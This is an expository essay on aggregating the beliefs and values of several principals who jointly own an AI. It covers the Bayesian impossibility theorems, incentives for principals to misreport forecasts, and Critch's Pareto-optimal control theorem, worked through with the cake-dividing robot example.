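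A bargain over a powerful AI meets some of the theorem's conditions. States know more about their own AI projects than their rivals do, and a state that expects to win a race may doubt that any shared policy would be better than racing. If everyone knew that failure to agree meant disaster for all, this obstacle would disappear, because the parties could adopt some fixed policy that all were known to prefer.

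The 1983 theorem has other conditions that may not hold. It assumes that each side's private value is independent of the other's, whereas two states' chances in the same race are closely connected. It also assumes that the parties can pay each other. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, consider payments practical on platforms that already charge for computing, but impractical where no central authority can enforce them. Without payments, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem fits the case better, and it is stricter. So the 1983 theorem does not prove that honest bargaining over an AI must fail, but there is no good reason to expect a better questionnaire to solve the problem.

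Dalrymple's random dictator policy rewards honesty when used alone. A principal's answer matters only if the lottery picks that principal, so the principal should name its real favourite. Once the solver uses the policy as a disagreement point, each answer also affects the bargain, and a principal may gain by naming a false favourite.

### Lying about a forecast

Critch also worried that principals might misreport their beliefs to exaggerate how much the machine's decisions affect them. One of his examples can show whether misreporting would benefit them. Alice and Bob have a robot that will give a cake to one of them or split it. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. The robot's camera will show the cake with either a red or a green tint. Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

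Suppose neither Alice nor Bob gets any cake without an agreement. If both report honestly, the Nash solution gives Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Each expects a utility of 27.

Now suppose Alice says that red is only 40% likely. Her prize for red then seems less valuable, so the solver compensates her with half the cake if it looks green. She still gets the whole cake if it looks red. By her real beliefs, she now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, while Bob's expectation falls to 18. Bob can do the same by saying that green is only 40% likely.

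| | Bob is honest | Bob lies |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | Alice 27, Bob 27 | Alice 18, Bob 29 |
| Alice lies | Alice 29, Bob 18 | Alice 20, Bob 20 |

Each principal does better by lying, whatever the other does. If both lie, the solver always splits the cake, and neither gets to make the bet they both wanted. Alice's lie works by making her own deal look worse, so principals may have reason to understate their prospects as well as to exaggerate them.

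Lying can also work under rules other than Nash's. If the solver added up the two expected utilities, Alice could get the same result by saying that red was 50% likely. A lie may hurt the liar more if the AI makes many decisions, because a Pareto-optimal policy gives more weight over time to whoever predicts better. Critch's theorem does not address lying, because it assumes that the parties already know each other's beliefs.

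### Trading information for influence

That assumption also leaves out cases in which one party has seen evidence that the other has not. If the upstream state has secret surveys of an aquifer, the downstream state should want to see them before it settles on a forecast. Critch suggests that the downstream state might accept a lower priority weight in exchange for access. The upstream state would gain influence over the AI, and the downstream state could choose a policy that served it better. But the downstream state cannot judge how useful the surveys are until it has seen them, and by then it has less reason to accept a lower weight.

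Critch proposes that each party say what it would believe given each forecast the other might hold. A solver could then look for a stable pair of forecasts, in which neither party would change its mind after learning the other's. There may be many such pairs. For example, if each party promises to adopt whatever probability of drought the other settles on, every probability from 0% to 100% is stable, and the procedure gives no reason to choose one over another.

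## Why no single belief and utility can serve principals who disagree about facts

Even if every principal reports honestly, a designer has to combine the reports. The simplest machine would have one set of probabilities and one utility function, each a compromise between those of its principals. Harsanyi's theorem shows that such a machine can serve them well if they share a prior. If they disagree about both facts and values, it will turn down some options that all of them prefer.

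### Averaging beliefs and values separately

Metschl, in *Agents in Discord*, gives a small example based on one that Howard Raiffa published in 1968. Alice and Bob must choose between two options, x and y, whose results depend on whether the state of the world is dry or wet. Alice thinks the probability of dry is 20%, and Bob thinks it is 70%.

| | Utility if dry | Utility if wet | Expected utility |
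|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, option x | 10 | 3 | 4.4 |
| Alice, option y | 1 | 6 | 5.0 |
| Bob, option x | 2 | 9 | 4.1 |
| Bob, option y | 9 | 2 | 6.9 |
| Averaged planner, option x | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Averaged planner, option y | 5 | 4 | 4.45 |

Alice and Bob both prefer y. A planner that averages their probabilities assigns a 45% probability to dry, and if it also averages their utilities, it chooses x. Changing that probability would not make it choose y, because x has the higher average utility in both states.

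The planner goes wrong by separating each person's values from that person's beliefs. Its scores of 6 and 4.45 are the averages for a group of four people: Alice, Bob, and two imaginary people, one with Alice's values and Bob's beliefs and the other with Bob's values and Alice's beliefs. The imaginary people get half the weight, and they strongly prefer x, with expected utilities of 7.9 and 7.6 for x but only 2.5 and 3.4 for y.

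Different weights can fix this case. If Alice counts for 20% in both averages and Bob for 80%, the planner chooses y, by 5.56 to 5.28. But the new planner will overrule them both on some other pair of options.

### Three versions of the theorem

Economists and statisticians have proved in several ways that no choice of weights avoids this problem unless it gives one person all the weight. They call that person a *dictator*, meaning only that the group adopts that person's probabilities, utilities or both, whatever the others think.

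Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, looked for a general procedure for group decisions that would work like an expected-utility maximiser. They required the group's beliefs to depend only on the members' beliefs, and its values only on their values. If the members all held the same belief, the group had to hold it too, and the procedure had to guarantee Pareto optimality. They proved that the only way to combine beliefs under these conditions is to copy one member's beliefs.

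That result left open a procedure in which the group's forecast could depend partly on what people wanted. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish ruled this out for two people in 1989. Without requiring beliefs and values to be combined separately, they asked whether any single pair of beliefs and utilities could respect all the preferences that the two people shared. If the two differ in both beliefs and values, the only pairs that can do this are the first person's own and the second person's own.

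Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, extended the result to any number of people. He used Savage's theory of choice, which derives a person's probabilities and utilities from their preferences without assuming known odds. Like the two-person result, his theorem applies to a single given group, so a designer cannot avoid it by building a machine for one specific set of owners.

With more than two people, the theorem needs further conditions, which Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* also sets out in a simpler framework. If nobody's probabilities are a weighted combination of the others', the group must adopt one person's utilities. If nobody's utilities are a weighted combination of the others', up to a constant, the group must adopt one person's probabilities. If both conditions hold, the group must adopt the probabilities and utilities of the same person.

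These results assume a weak form of unanimity, which binds the group only when everyone strictly prefers the same option. A stronger form also requires the group to prefer an option that is better for one person and no worse for anyone else. Even dictatorship fails this stronger requirement, so no single belief and utility can meet all the conditions. If Alice is the dictator and is indifferent between two options, the group is indifferent too, even if Bob prefers one of them.

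### The proof for two principals

Let p1 and p2 be the principals' probabilities, u1 and u2 their utility functions, and p0 and u0 the group's probability and utility function. The proof has three steps.

First, because the group respects unanimity, its expected utility must be a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, plus a constant. This follows from the same geometry as Harsanyi's theorem, except that each principal uses their own probabilities. The weights, a and b, are nonnegative, and at least one is positive.

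Second, choose some neutral outcome and set everyone's utility for it to zero. Now consider an option that leads to outcome r in state s and to the neutral outcome in every other state. Only state s contributes to anyone's expected utility, so for every state and every outcome

p0(s)·u0(r) = a·p1(s)·u1(r) + b·p2(s)·u2(r)

Third, add up this equation over all the states. Each set of probabilities adds up to 1, which leaves u0 = a·u1 + b·u2. Putting this back into the equation gives

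a·p0(s)·u1 + b·p0(s)·u2 = a·p1(s)·u1 + b·p2(s)·u2

Suppose u1 and u2 are linearly independent, which means that neither is simply a multiple of the other. The two sides can then match for every outcome only if the coefficients match:

a·p0(s) = a·p1(s) and b·p0(s) = b·p2(s)

If a is not zero, the group's probability equals the first principal's in every state, and if b is not zero, it equals the second principal's. So if both weights are nonzero, the principals must have the same beliefs. If their beliefs differ, one weight must be zero, and the other principal is the dictator.

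With Metschl's numbers, if a and b are both 1, respecting unanimity requires the group to value outcomes at 0.2·u1 + 0.7·u2 when it is dry and at 0.8·u1 + 0.3·u2 when it is wet. Bob's utility counts three and a half times as much as Alice's in the dry state and less than half as much in the wet one. Changing the probability of a state multiplies both of that state's weights by the same factor, so it cannot change their ratio.

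A side bet gives the same result without algebra. Suppose the planner can change Alice's utility without affecting Bob's, and offers her a gain of 3 if it is wet and a loss of 7 if it is dry. By her own probabilities, the bet is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 7 = 1. To give Bob a reason to approve, add a gift worth 0.1 to him in either state. Both now want the deal. The planner that gives Alice 20% of the weight thinks dry is 60% likely, so it scores the deal at

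0.2 × (0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 7) + 0.8 × 0.1 = −0.52

and turns it down. Someone could construct a similar bet against any planner that gives Alice some weight but doesn't share her beliefs. The same is true for Bob, and the planner can't share both their beliefs.

### How much disagreement it takes

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) explains why any difference in belief is enough to cause this problem, using Savage's assumption that events can always be divided more finely. Suppose Alice thinks dry weather is 61% likely and Bob thinks it is 60% likely. Add a wheel that both agree has an 82.5% chance of stopping on red. Alice now gives "dry and red" a probability of about 50.3%, and Bob gives it 49.5%. If they want opposite outcomes, both would like a deal in which Alice gets her way when it is dry and the wheel stops on red, and Bob gets his way otherwise.

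Compared with tossing a fair coin, though, this bet improves each person's chances by at most half a percentage point. By the theorem, a planner with a single belief will miss some deals, but those deals may be worth very little. The loss is serious when the principals disagree strongly about something that matters greatly to them, such as whether the winner of an AI race would survive it.

Larger groups can also be exceptions. Suppose the two imaginary people in Metschl's example really existed and had equal votes. The averaged planner would then represent all four people and respect every preference they shared. Averaging beliefs and utilities separately works with equal weights if people's beliefs are statistically independent of their values. A large population might come close to this on some questions. A few states bargaining over AI seem less likely to, because a government that wants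 to build a system quickly may well be more confident that the system is safe.

Principals can't always resolve their disagreements by talking. As Metschl notes, Harsanyi thought rational people with the same information would hold the same beliefs. Robert Aumann later proved that people who start with the same prior must agree once their current probabilities are common knowledge. But Aumann's result doesn't apply to people whose priors differ, and Metschl points out that people often have to decide before they have enough evidence to settle the matter. Critch and Russell assume that the principals have already taken each other's opinions into account and still disagree.

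### Replacing the single prior with a set

If no single probability distribution can represent the group's beliefs, a set of distributions, called a credal set, might. In a model named after the economist Truman Bewley, someone prefers one option to another only if it has a higher expected utility under every distribution in their set. If neither option does, they don't rank the two.

Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, describes a 2016 result by Eric Danan and colleagues about groups whose members each hold a set of beliefs. If a planner respects unanimity, its own set must lie inside the overlap of the sets of all members with any weight.

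In the river example, suppose the upstream state puts the chance of drought between 10% and 30%, and the downstream state puts it between 20% and 40%. The planner can then use any range within 20–30%. If the ranges are instead 10–20% and 30–40%, they don't overlap, and the planner has to ignore one of the states.

This is much less demanding than exact agreement, but a planner with a credal set will leave some pairs of options unranked. An AI that has to act would need another rule to choose between them.

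Nakamura tried to make the model more flexible by letting people regard some probabilities as more plausible than others, but this made agreement harder. The planner can give everyone some weight only if they all consider the same distribution *most* plausible. If the upstream state's best guess is 20% and the downstream state's is 21%, the planner must give one of them no weight, even if both consider the whole range from 10% to 40% fairly plausible. Preferences of this kind can also be intransitive, so a planner might prefer plan A to plan B and plan B to plan C, but not plan A to plan C.

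A different problem arises even when the principals accept the same set of probabilities. Suppose both states agree that the chance of drought is between 10% and 40%, and the planner gives the two states equal weight.

| | Upstream utility, drought / no drought | Downstream utility, drought / no drought | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 2 / 2 | 7 / 7 | 9 |
| Variable plan | 10 / 0 | 0 / 10 | 10 |

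The planner prefers the variable plan because its total is always 10. But its expected utility is between 1 and 4 for the upstream state and between 6 and 9 for the downstream state, so neither state would rank it above the fixed plan. Kurata and Nakamura, in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), consider a rule that lets a group rank one option at least as high as another only if at least one member does. When they combine this rule with ordinary unanimity, they get the old result that either everyone with any weight has the same single prior or there is a dictator.

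With the same two plans, a planner that judges plans by their worst case, as Dalrymple's does, can reject the plan both states prefer. Each state, judging by its own worst case, prefers the fixed plan, by 2 to 1 upstream and by 7 to 6 downstream. But a planner that adds up the utilities before finding the worst case chooses the variable plan, by 10 to 9. A bargaining solver can avoid this by finding each state's worst case separately and then combining the results. This respects unanimity, but the solver is no longer planning with a single utility function.

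### Giving up some unanimity

Mongin reports that most writers on the subject would rather weaken the unanimity condition than let the group break the rules of rational choice. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler restrict the condition to options whose probabilities everyone agrees on, which lets the group average beliefs and utilities separately. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, uses another weaker condition, under which the group averages utilities but combines beliefs by multiplication. Unlike a planner that averages probabilities, this group also updates its beliefs correctly on new evidence.

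A jointly owned AI could follow either rule using ordinary planning software, but its owners would have to accept that the AI might choose x when both of them wanted y.

Rules that combine beliefs and values separately also require more information. Mongin gives the example of an insurer who asks a panel of experts about a new policy. The insurer can find out which version of the policy every expert prefers without knowing anything about probability. To combine the experts' beliefs and values separately, the insurer has to measure both, and so faces all the difficulties of eliciting utilities and forecasts.

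### Letting utility depend on the state

The proof assumes that an outcome has the same utility in every state of the world. This is often false even for one person. The usual example in the literature is that a fortune is worth much less to a person in states where they are dead than in states where they are alive.

Without this assumption, the contradiction disappears. The group can treat the two states as equally likely and value outcomes at 0.2·u1 + 0.7·u2 when it is dry and 0.8·u1 + 0.3·u2 when it is wet. This gives the weighted sum that unanimity requires, and Mongin shows that such a group meets even the strong form of the condition.

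The drawback is that the group no longer has definite beliefs. As Mongin puts it, "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox." A planner could treat dry weather as 90% likely instead of 50%, divide all the dry utilities by 1.8, multiply all the wet ones by 5, and make the same choices as before, so its behaviour does not determine its beliefs about the weather.

Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed a way to recover people's beliefs. They would ask people what they would choose if they held certain stated probabilities, use the answers to work out how utility varies between states, and then infer their real probabilities. Mongin applied this method to groups and found that much of the impossibility returns, provided the group also respects unanimity in the hypothetical choices. The group's relative probabilities must then match one person's across any set of states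 in which people's values differ enough.

His example has two people on holiday. In excellent or fair weather, one cares whether they go rock climbing or canoeing, and the other cares whether they have a picnic or a swim. In bad weather, neither cares about any of these. The condition about different values can then hold in excellent and fair weather but fails in bad weather, so the theorem doesn't apply to all states together. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane examined the two-person case in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991) and also found that a compromise was possible only under very restrictive conditions, even when utilities could vary with the state and an observer could identify those utilities.

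An AI does not need to have beliefs that an observer could recover in this way. Critch and Russell show that every Pareto-optimal policy is also the best policy for a single planner that imagines a hidden coin toss. If the coin comes up for Alice, the world works as she believes and only her utility counts. If it comes up for Bob, his beliefs and utility apply. The chance of each result is that principal's weight. With a fair coin, Metschl's example becomes:

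| Coin | Weather | Probability | Score of x | Score of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Dry | 0.10 | 10 | 1 |
| Alice | Wet | 0.40 | 3 | 6 |
| Bob | Dry | 0.35 | 2 | 9 |
| Bob | Wet | 0.15 | 9 | 2 |
| Expected score | | | 4.25 | 5.95 |

This planner chooses y. Like the averaged planner, it gives dry weather a total probability of 45%, but it never pairs Alice's values with Bob's beliefs. Its utility is state-dependent, and the state includes whose view of the world is correct. Of all the options, this seems the best suited to owners who want their AI to respect every preference they share. It works when their beliefs have nothing in common, it always ranks the available policies, and engineers can use standard planning methods with it.

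The planner's 45% probability of dry weather, however, depends on how the owners' utilities are scaled, so it isn't a weather forecast. If Bob's representatives double all his utilities, the planner can keep the same policy by changing the weights from one-half each to two-thirds for Alice and one-third for Bob. This lowers its probability of dry weather to about 37%, although nobody has learned anything about the weather. To predict rain, the owners would need a separate forecasting model.

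The planner must also apply its weights to whole policies, before it observes anything. Critch and Russell prove this with the cake-dividing robot, whose owners, Alice and Bob, each value a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Both like the policy that gives Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green.

Now suppose the robot waits until it has seen the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that add up to 1. Splitting the cake always scores 20. Giving Alice all of it scores 30 times her weight, so the robot will do this on red only if her weight is at least two-thirds. Likewise, it will give Bob the whole cake on green only if his weight is at least two-thirds, so no fixed pair of weights can produce both results.

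## How control shifts toward the principal who predicts better

The cake-dividing robot's problem is that it applies fixed weights after it has seen the cake. In 2017 Critch worked out how the weights have to change. A Pareto-optimal AI judges each principal's interests by that principal's own beliefs, and over time it gives more weight to whichever principal assigned a higher probability to what the AI has observed. Critch and Russell restated this as the "Pareto-optimal control theorem". *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) presented the theorem again and added a small experiment.

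### A world the AI can only partly see

All three papers model the AI's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard description of planning with incomplete information. The AI can't see the state of the world directly. At each step it receives an observation that depends on the state, such as a camera image, and then chooses an action. The state then changes, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. After a fixed number of steps the process ends, and a utility function scores the whole sequence of states.

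Each principal has a separate POMDP, which contains the principal's utility function and beliefs about how likely each starting state is, how actions change the state, and how likely each observation is in each state. The principals have to agree only on which actions the AI can take, which observations it can receive, and how many steps there are. They can disagree about which states the world can be in. In the river example, the upstream state's model could include an aquifer that the downstream state doesn't believe in, as long as both models predict readings from the same gauges.

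In Critch's version of the cake example, Alice and Bob agree that there is a cake in the room but disagree about how the robot's camera will tint it. In Critch and Russell's version, they disagree about the colour of the cake itself. The calculation is the same in both versions because the policy depends only on what the robot sees.

### Nine policies for one cake

Alice is 90% sure the colour is red, Bob is 90% sure it is green, and each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. The robot has three possible actions for each colour, so it has nine deterministic policies.

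| If red, cake goes to | If green, cake goes to | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Alice | 30 | 0 |
| Alice | Both (split) | 29 | 18 |
| Alice | Bob | 27 | 27 |
| Both (split) | Bob | 18 | 29 |
| Bob | Bob | 0 | 30 |
| Both (split) | Both (split) | 20 | 20 |
| Both (split) | Alice | 21 | 2 |
| Bob | Both (split) | 2 | 21 |
| Bob | Alice | 3 | 3 |

Each column is calculated from that person's own beliefs. The policies in the top five rows are Pareto optimal. The other four policies, including the equal split, are worse for both Alice and Bob than the policy that gives each of them 27. Neither of them cares what colour the cake is, but a policy that ignores the colour misses the gains both could expect from their disagreement about it.

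The proof of the theorem begins by letting the AI draw a random number before it starts and use it to choose one policy to follow throughout. A fair coin toss between always favouring Alice and always favouring Bob gives each of them an expected utility of 15. In general, mixing two policies gives a pair of expected utilities on the straight line between the two policies' own pairs. This works even though Alice and Bob disagree about the cake, because they agree about the coin and each person's expected utility is calculated using only that person's beliefs. The pairs of expected utilities that the AI can reach therefore fill a convex polygon.

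The geometry behind Harsanyi's theorem then applies. Every Pareto-optimal policy maximises

w1·E1[U1] + w2·E2[U2]

for some nonnegative weights w1 and w2 that add up to 1. The difference is that E1 uses Alice's probabilities and E2 uses Bob's, so nobody can merge the two terms into the expected value of a single utility function.

In the table, the 27–27 policy is best when Alice's weight is between 2/11 and 9/11. If her weight is between 9/11 and 18/19, she gets the whole cake on red and half on green, and above 18/19 she always gets all of it. The pattern for Bob is the mirror image.

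Disagreement about the facts can widen the range of weights for which a single policy is best. When Ana and Ben both thought dry weather was 50% likely, gardening if dry and cleaning if wet was the best policy for weights on Ana between 4/9 and 2/3. If Ana is 80% sure of dry weather and Ben is 80% sure of wet, the same policy is best for weights between 1/6 and 8/9, so they have less reason to argue about the exact weights.

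### From a hidden coin to shifting weights

These weights apply to whole policies, but the AI has to choose one action at a time. To connect the two, the proof uses the hidden coin toss from the previous section, which decides whose POMDP is real. The coin selects Alice's with probability w1 and Bob's with probability w2. The result stays fixed throughout, and the AI never observes it directly.

A policy's expected payoff in this combined world equals the weighted sum above. A Pareto-optimal policy is therefore optimal for a single ordinary POMDP, and the rest of the proof follows from two standard results about POMDPs.

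Under Bellman's principle of optimality, an optimal policy always takes the action with the highest expected utility given the history so far, assuming that it will also choose well later. It can ignore what it would have done after other histories, so a planner can start from the last step and work backwards.

The other is Bayes' rule. Whatever the AI observes is evidence about the coin. After a given history, the probability that the coin came up for principal j is proportional to

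w_j × P_j(observations so far, given the actions taken)

Here P_j is the probability that principal j's beliefs assigned to those observations. Combining the two results, the AI should choose the action that maximises

w1·P1(o | a)·E1[U1 | h] + w2·P2(o | a)·E2[U2 | h]

where h is the history so far, o and a are the observations and actions in it, and each expectation takes account of the action under consideration and the AI's later choices. The products w1·P1(o | a) and w2·P2(o | a) are the principals' priority weights. The starting weights w1 and w2 never change, so all the movement comes from the probabilities. Because only the ratio between the priority weights affects the choice, the AI can rescale them to add up to 1. With more than two principals, each adds one more term.

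The probabilities treat the AI's actions as given, so only the way the world responds to those actions can favour one principal over the other. The AI's own choices don't count as evidence for or against either principal, because both know the policy and would predict those choices equally well.

### Settling the bet

If Alice and Bob start with weights of one-half each and the cake looks red, Alice's priority weight becomes ½ × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes ½ × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to sum to one, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. If the cake looks green, the weights are reversed.

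| Action | Score after red (weights 0.9 and 0.1) | Score after green (weights 0.1 and 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cake to Alice | 27 | 3 |
| Split | 20 | 20 |
| Whole cake to Bob | 3 | 27 |

The robot gives Alice the cake on red and Bob the cake on green, which is the bet they both wanted. A robot that stored no weights and just followed the instruction "red for Alice, green for Bob" would do the same, and the theorem covers it too, since it acts as if its weights had shifted.

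Fixed weights seem unable to produce this bet, because Alice and Bob each need at least two-thirds of the weight to get a whole cake. A possible exception is a tie, which the robot could break using the colour. If Alice's weight is exactly 1/3, splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob both score 20. Critch finds that Alice still can't expect more than 20 in this case.

| Alice's fixed weight | What the robot does | What Alice and Bob expect |
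|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Always gives Bob the cake | 0 and 30 |
| Exactly 1/3 | Splits it or gives it to Bob | Alice at most 20 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Always splits it | 20 and 20 |
| Exactly 2/3 | Splits it or gives it to Alice | Bob at most 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Always gives Alice the cake | 30 and 0 |

No row gives both of them 27, and in every row at least one of them would rather have the bet.

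The bet also gives the robot a reason to look at the cake. Neither Alice nor Bob, acting alone, would give up any utility to learn its colour. But if the robot couldn't see the colour and weighted them equally, its best option would be to split the cake, so looking is worth up to 7 units of utility to each of them. A jointly owned AI might therefore use resources to settle questions that none of its owners would investigate on their own.

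### What counts as a better prediction

Each observation multiplies the ratio of the principals' priority weights by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. A red cake makes Alice's weight nine times larger relative to Bob's. If the robot later divided a second cake, and Alice and Bob each gave it the same probabilities of being red or green as they gave the first, whatever color the first turned out to be, a green second cake would return the weights to their original ratio.

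A confident prediction raises a principal's relative weight only if it turns out to be right. Against someone who says that red and green are equally likely, Alice's relative weight rises by a factor of 1.8 if the cake is red and falls by a factor of 5 if it is green. Beliefs about things the AI never observes have no effect on the weights. If two states disagree about what an AI race would lead to, but their models predict the same observations for as long as the AI runs, their relative weights don't change. The AI keeps judging each state's interests by that state's own view of the race, even if that view is badly mistaken.

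Predicting better increases a principal's weight but doesn't always give that principal full control. If Alice were only 60% sure of red and Bob only 60% sure of green, seeing red would raise Alice's weight to 0.6. That is below the two-thirds threshold, so the robot would still split the cake. One of the conference referees, whose reports were published with *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (NeurIPS 2018), therefore overstated the result by saying that the agent maximises the utility of whichever principal has the most accurate beliefs.

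When the principals share all their beliefs, they assign the same probability to every observation. Both priority weights then change by the same factor, so their ratio stays fixed. This gives Harsanyi's form as a special case. On Ana and Ben's first Saturday, both thought dry weather was 50% likely, so a dry morning halved both weights and left the robot's priorities unchanged.

Economists had already found the same mechanism in markets. QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets* explains a 2006 model by Lawrence Blume and David Easley in which a planner divides a supply of goods between two people with different beliefs. If the first person's starting weight is λ, and the first person gave the history so far l times the probability that the second did, the first person's share is

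λ·l / (1 − λ + λ·l)

With equal starting weights and l = 9, this is 90%. The formula assumes that each person's utility is the logarithm of what they consume. If Alice and Bob had such utilities and the robot could cut the cake anywhere, Alice would get 90% of a red cake and 10% of a green one. The winner takes everything in the original example only because of its particular utilities and its three ways of dividing the cake. As QuantEcon explains, people who could trade claims on future goods in advance would reach the same division without a planner, given suitable starting wealth. The AI theorem is more general in that it allows the planner's actions to change the world and what the planner observes next.

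### What the principals must know and promise

The theorem assumes that the principals have common knowledge of the policy and of one another's beliefs. Each knows what the others believe, knows that the others know this, and so on. They have also finished learning from each other and still disagree. Critch calls this a "persistent disagreement" and calls the assumption critical.

For example, if Bob had glimpsed the cake through the bakery window, Alice would treat his confidence in green as evidence. If that lowered her own estimate from 90% to 50%, the bet would be worth only 15 to her, and she would rather split the cake. A solver that still used 90% would have chosen a policy she no longer wanted. Critch and Russell leave open how principals should reach a stable disagreement, or how an AI could do without one.

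One referee also doubted that principals would be willing or able to report their beliefs precisely enough, and another pointed to planning methods for parties who can't give precise probabilities. Imprecision matters for a design that uses credal sets, because a principal with a range of probabilities has a range of priority weights, and the theorem does not determine which to use.

Principals benefit from supplying a model that predicts well, which the second of these NeurIPS referees liked and thought removed the problem of cheating. But Alice can still gain by understating her confidence in red. If she claims 50%, her priority weight after red falls, but it is still high enough for her to get the whole cake. After green, her weight is about 0.36 instead of 0.1, which is just enough to make the robot split the cake.

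Principals must also keep to the agreement. Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing and has good reason to want a new agreement. Critch and Russell say that more attractive contracts could help negotiations succeed, provided the parties still uphold them after the implicit bets are settled. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a losing party may be tempted to stop cooperating. In the Blume–Easley model, a background enforcement procedure makes everyone deliver what they promised.

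If Bob could force a split whenever the cake was red, but Alice had no such power when it was green, the bet would be worth only 18 to her. She would do better to insist on an equal split from the start. So a principal who might break the agreement later can make the bet unattractive now, even if nobody ever breaks it. For two states sharing a powerful AI, with no court to enforce their agreement, the assumption that both will keep it seems the hardest to satisfy.

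The mathematics leaves out anything the principals do after they switch the AI on. Real principals would still be part of its environment and could try to influence it, retrain it or mislead its sensors. Critch and Russell list this as a separate technical challenge.

Critch's model also assumes a clean line between the AI and the world around it, which Critch considers highly inappropriate for a machine that others might copy or simulate. Someone who could run a copy might learn whether the AI would give in to a particular threat, and make the threat only if it would. The AI's policy would then affect the world before the AI acted. Bellman's principle doesn't cover such cases, and Critch knew of no equivalent that did, so the step from whole policies to single actions would no longer be justified.

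One referee objected to Pareto optimality itself, on the grounds that people often prefer a fair arrangement to a Pareto-optimal one that favours somebody else. That is a good reason to reject a policy that always gives Alice the cake, even though that policy is Pareto optimal. It is a weaker reason to accept the equal split, which is fair but not Pareto optimal, because the bet treats Alice and Bob just as equally and both expect more from it. The objection is about the starting weights, which the theorem leaves to the bargainers.

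### When a weight is zero

The papers state that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it satisfies the formula for some pair of weights. Whether this is right depends on the definition of Pareto optimality. The papers by Critch and by Desai and colleagues count a policy as Pareto optimal unless another policy is better for *both* principals. Critch and Russell use the stricter definition, which also rules out a policy if another is better for one principal and no worse for the other.

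Under the stricter definition, the theorem fails when one weight is zero. For example, the robot might also have a cup of tea, which Bob would enjoy and Alice doesn't care about. If Alice has all the weight, the policy of giving her the cake and pouring the tea down the sink satisfies the formula. But serving Bob the tea would help him without making her worse off, so the policy isn't Pareto optimal in the strict sense. It meets the looser definition because no other policy is better for Alice.

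Requiring both starting weights to be positive fixes this, because every policy that satisfies the formula is then strictly Pareto optimal. The requirement excludes no strictly Pareto-optimal policy, since every strictly Pareto-optimal point of a shape with finitely many corners and straight sides has positive weights. If Alice's weight is 0.95, she can still get the whole cake every time, and Bob will also get his tea.

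A priority weight can also reach zero later. If Alice had been certain of red and the cake turned out to be green, she would lose all her weight, and no later observation could restore it. The robot could then pour away *her* tea, and the policy would still be Pareto optimal ex ante, because she had given this situation zero probability. If both principals had ruled out what the robot saw, both terms in the formula would be zero and the robot could do anything. Designers would be wise not to accept a probability of exactly zero from anyone.

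The "only if" half needs one more qualification, because the formula as stated applies even after histories that the policy's own choices prevent. A policy could violate the formula after those histories and still be Pareto optimal, since neither principal expects them to arise. Such violations don't affect what the AI does in practice.

### Bets and moral discoveries

The theorem is most naturally understood as a rule for settling bets. Critch and Russell give the example of two people who bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer affects nothing else in their lives, but it matters to whoever holds the money. A jointly owned AI holds its own future effort, which is more valuable than money, and a Pareto-optimal policy includes every bet that both principals would want and the AI could settle.

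In Critch's example, Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. If they start with equal weights, Alice's priority weight rises to about 82% if the Horsemen appear and falls to about 11% if they don't. Both principals are happy with this beforehand because each expects to gain influence in the outcome they think is more likely.

He also offers a stranger reading, in which the AI is learning moral facts. The hidden coin determines both how the world works and whose utility function is "correct", so as the AI gathers evidence about the world, it also becomes more confident about what it ought to pursue. He admits that the coin is a fiction and that mixing "is" and "ought" is often considered a mistake. But he suggests that a person whose mind combined several outlooks in roughly this way might experience the shift in priorities as finding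 the answer to a moral question.

This is hard to take seriously as a description of what the AI has learned, though it is an interesting guess about psychology. The cake's red tint is not evidence about who deserves it, and the AI's supposed moral confidence depends on how the utilities are scaled, as the planner's probability of dry weather did in the previous section. Doubling Bob's utilities and adjusting the starting weights to match would raise the robot's confidence in Alice's utility function after a red cake from 90% to about 95%, without changing its policy.

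### Why this does not contradict the impossibility results

The cake robot avoids the impossibility results by not having a fixed utility function over outcomes. In *Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty*, Chambers and Hayashi (2017) show that Savage's axioms P3 and P4 each conflict with the strong form of unanimity, and the robot violates both axioms.

P3 requires the ranking of outcomes to be the same whatever event has occurred, but the robot would rather give the cake to Alice after red and to Bob after green. P4 requires a planner to bet on the same event whatever the prize, but the robot would bet on red if the prize were an extra cake for Alice and on green if it were an extra cake for Bob. Chambers and Hayashi, like Mongin, find that a planner can still maximise expected utility if utility may depend on the state, as it does with the hidden coin.

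This escape has a drawback when people judge the outcome afterwards. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, distinguish respecting shared preferences before uncertainty is resolved from evaluating the results afterwards. A planner can do both when everyone uses the same probabilities, but not always when the probabilities differ, and the theorem requires only the first. Suppose a planner adds up Alice's and Bob's utilities after the cake has appeared. A split is worth 40, and giving either person the whole cake is worth 30. Splitting is better for both colours, so this planner would reject the bet under any forecast.

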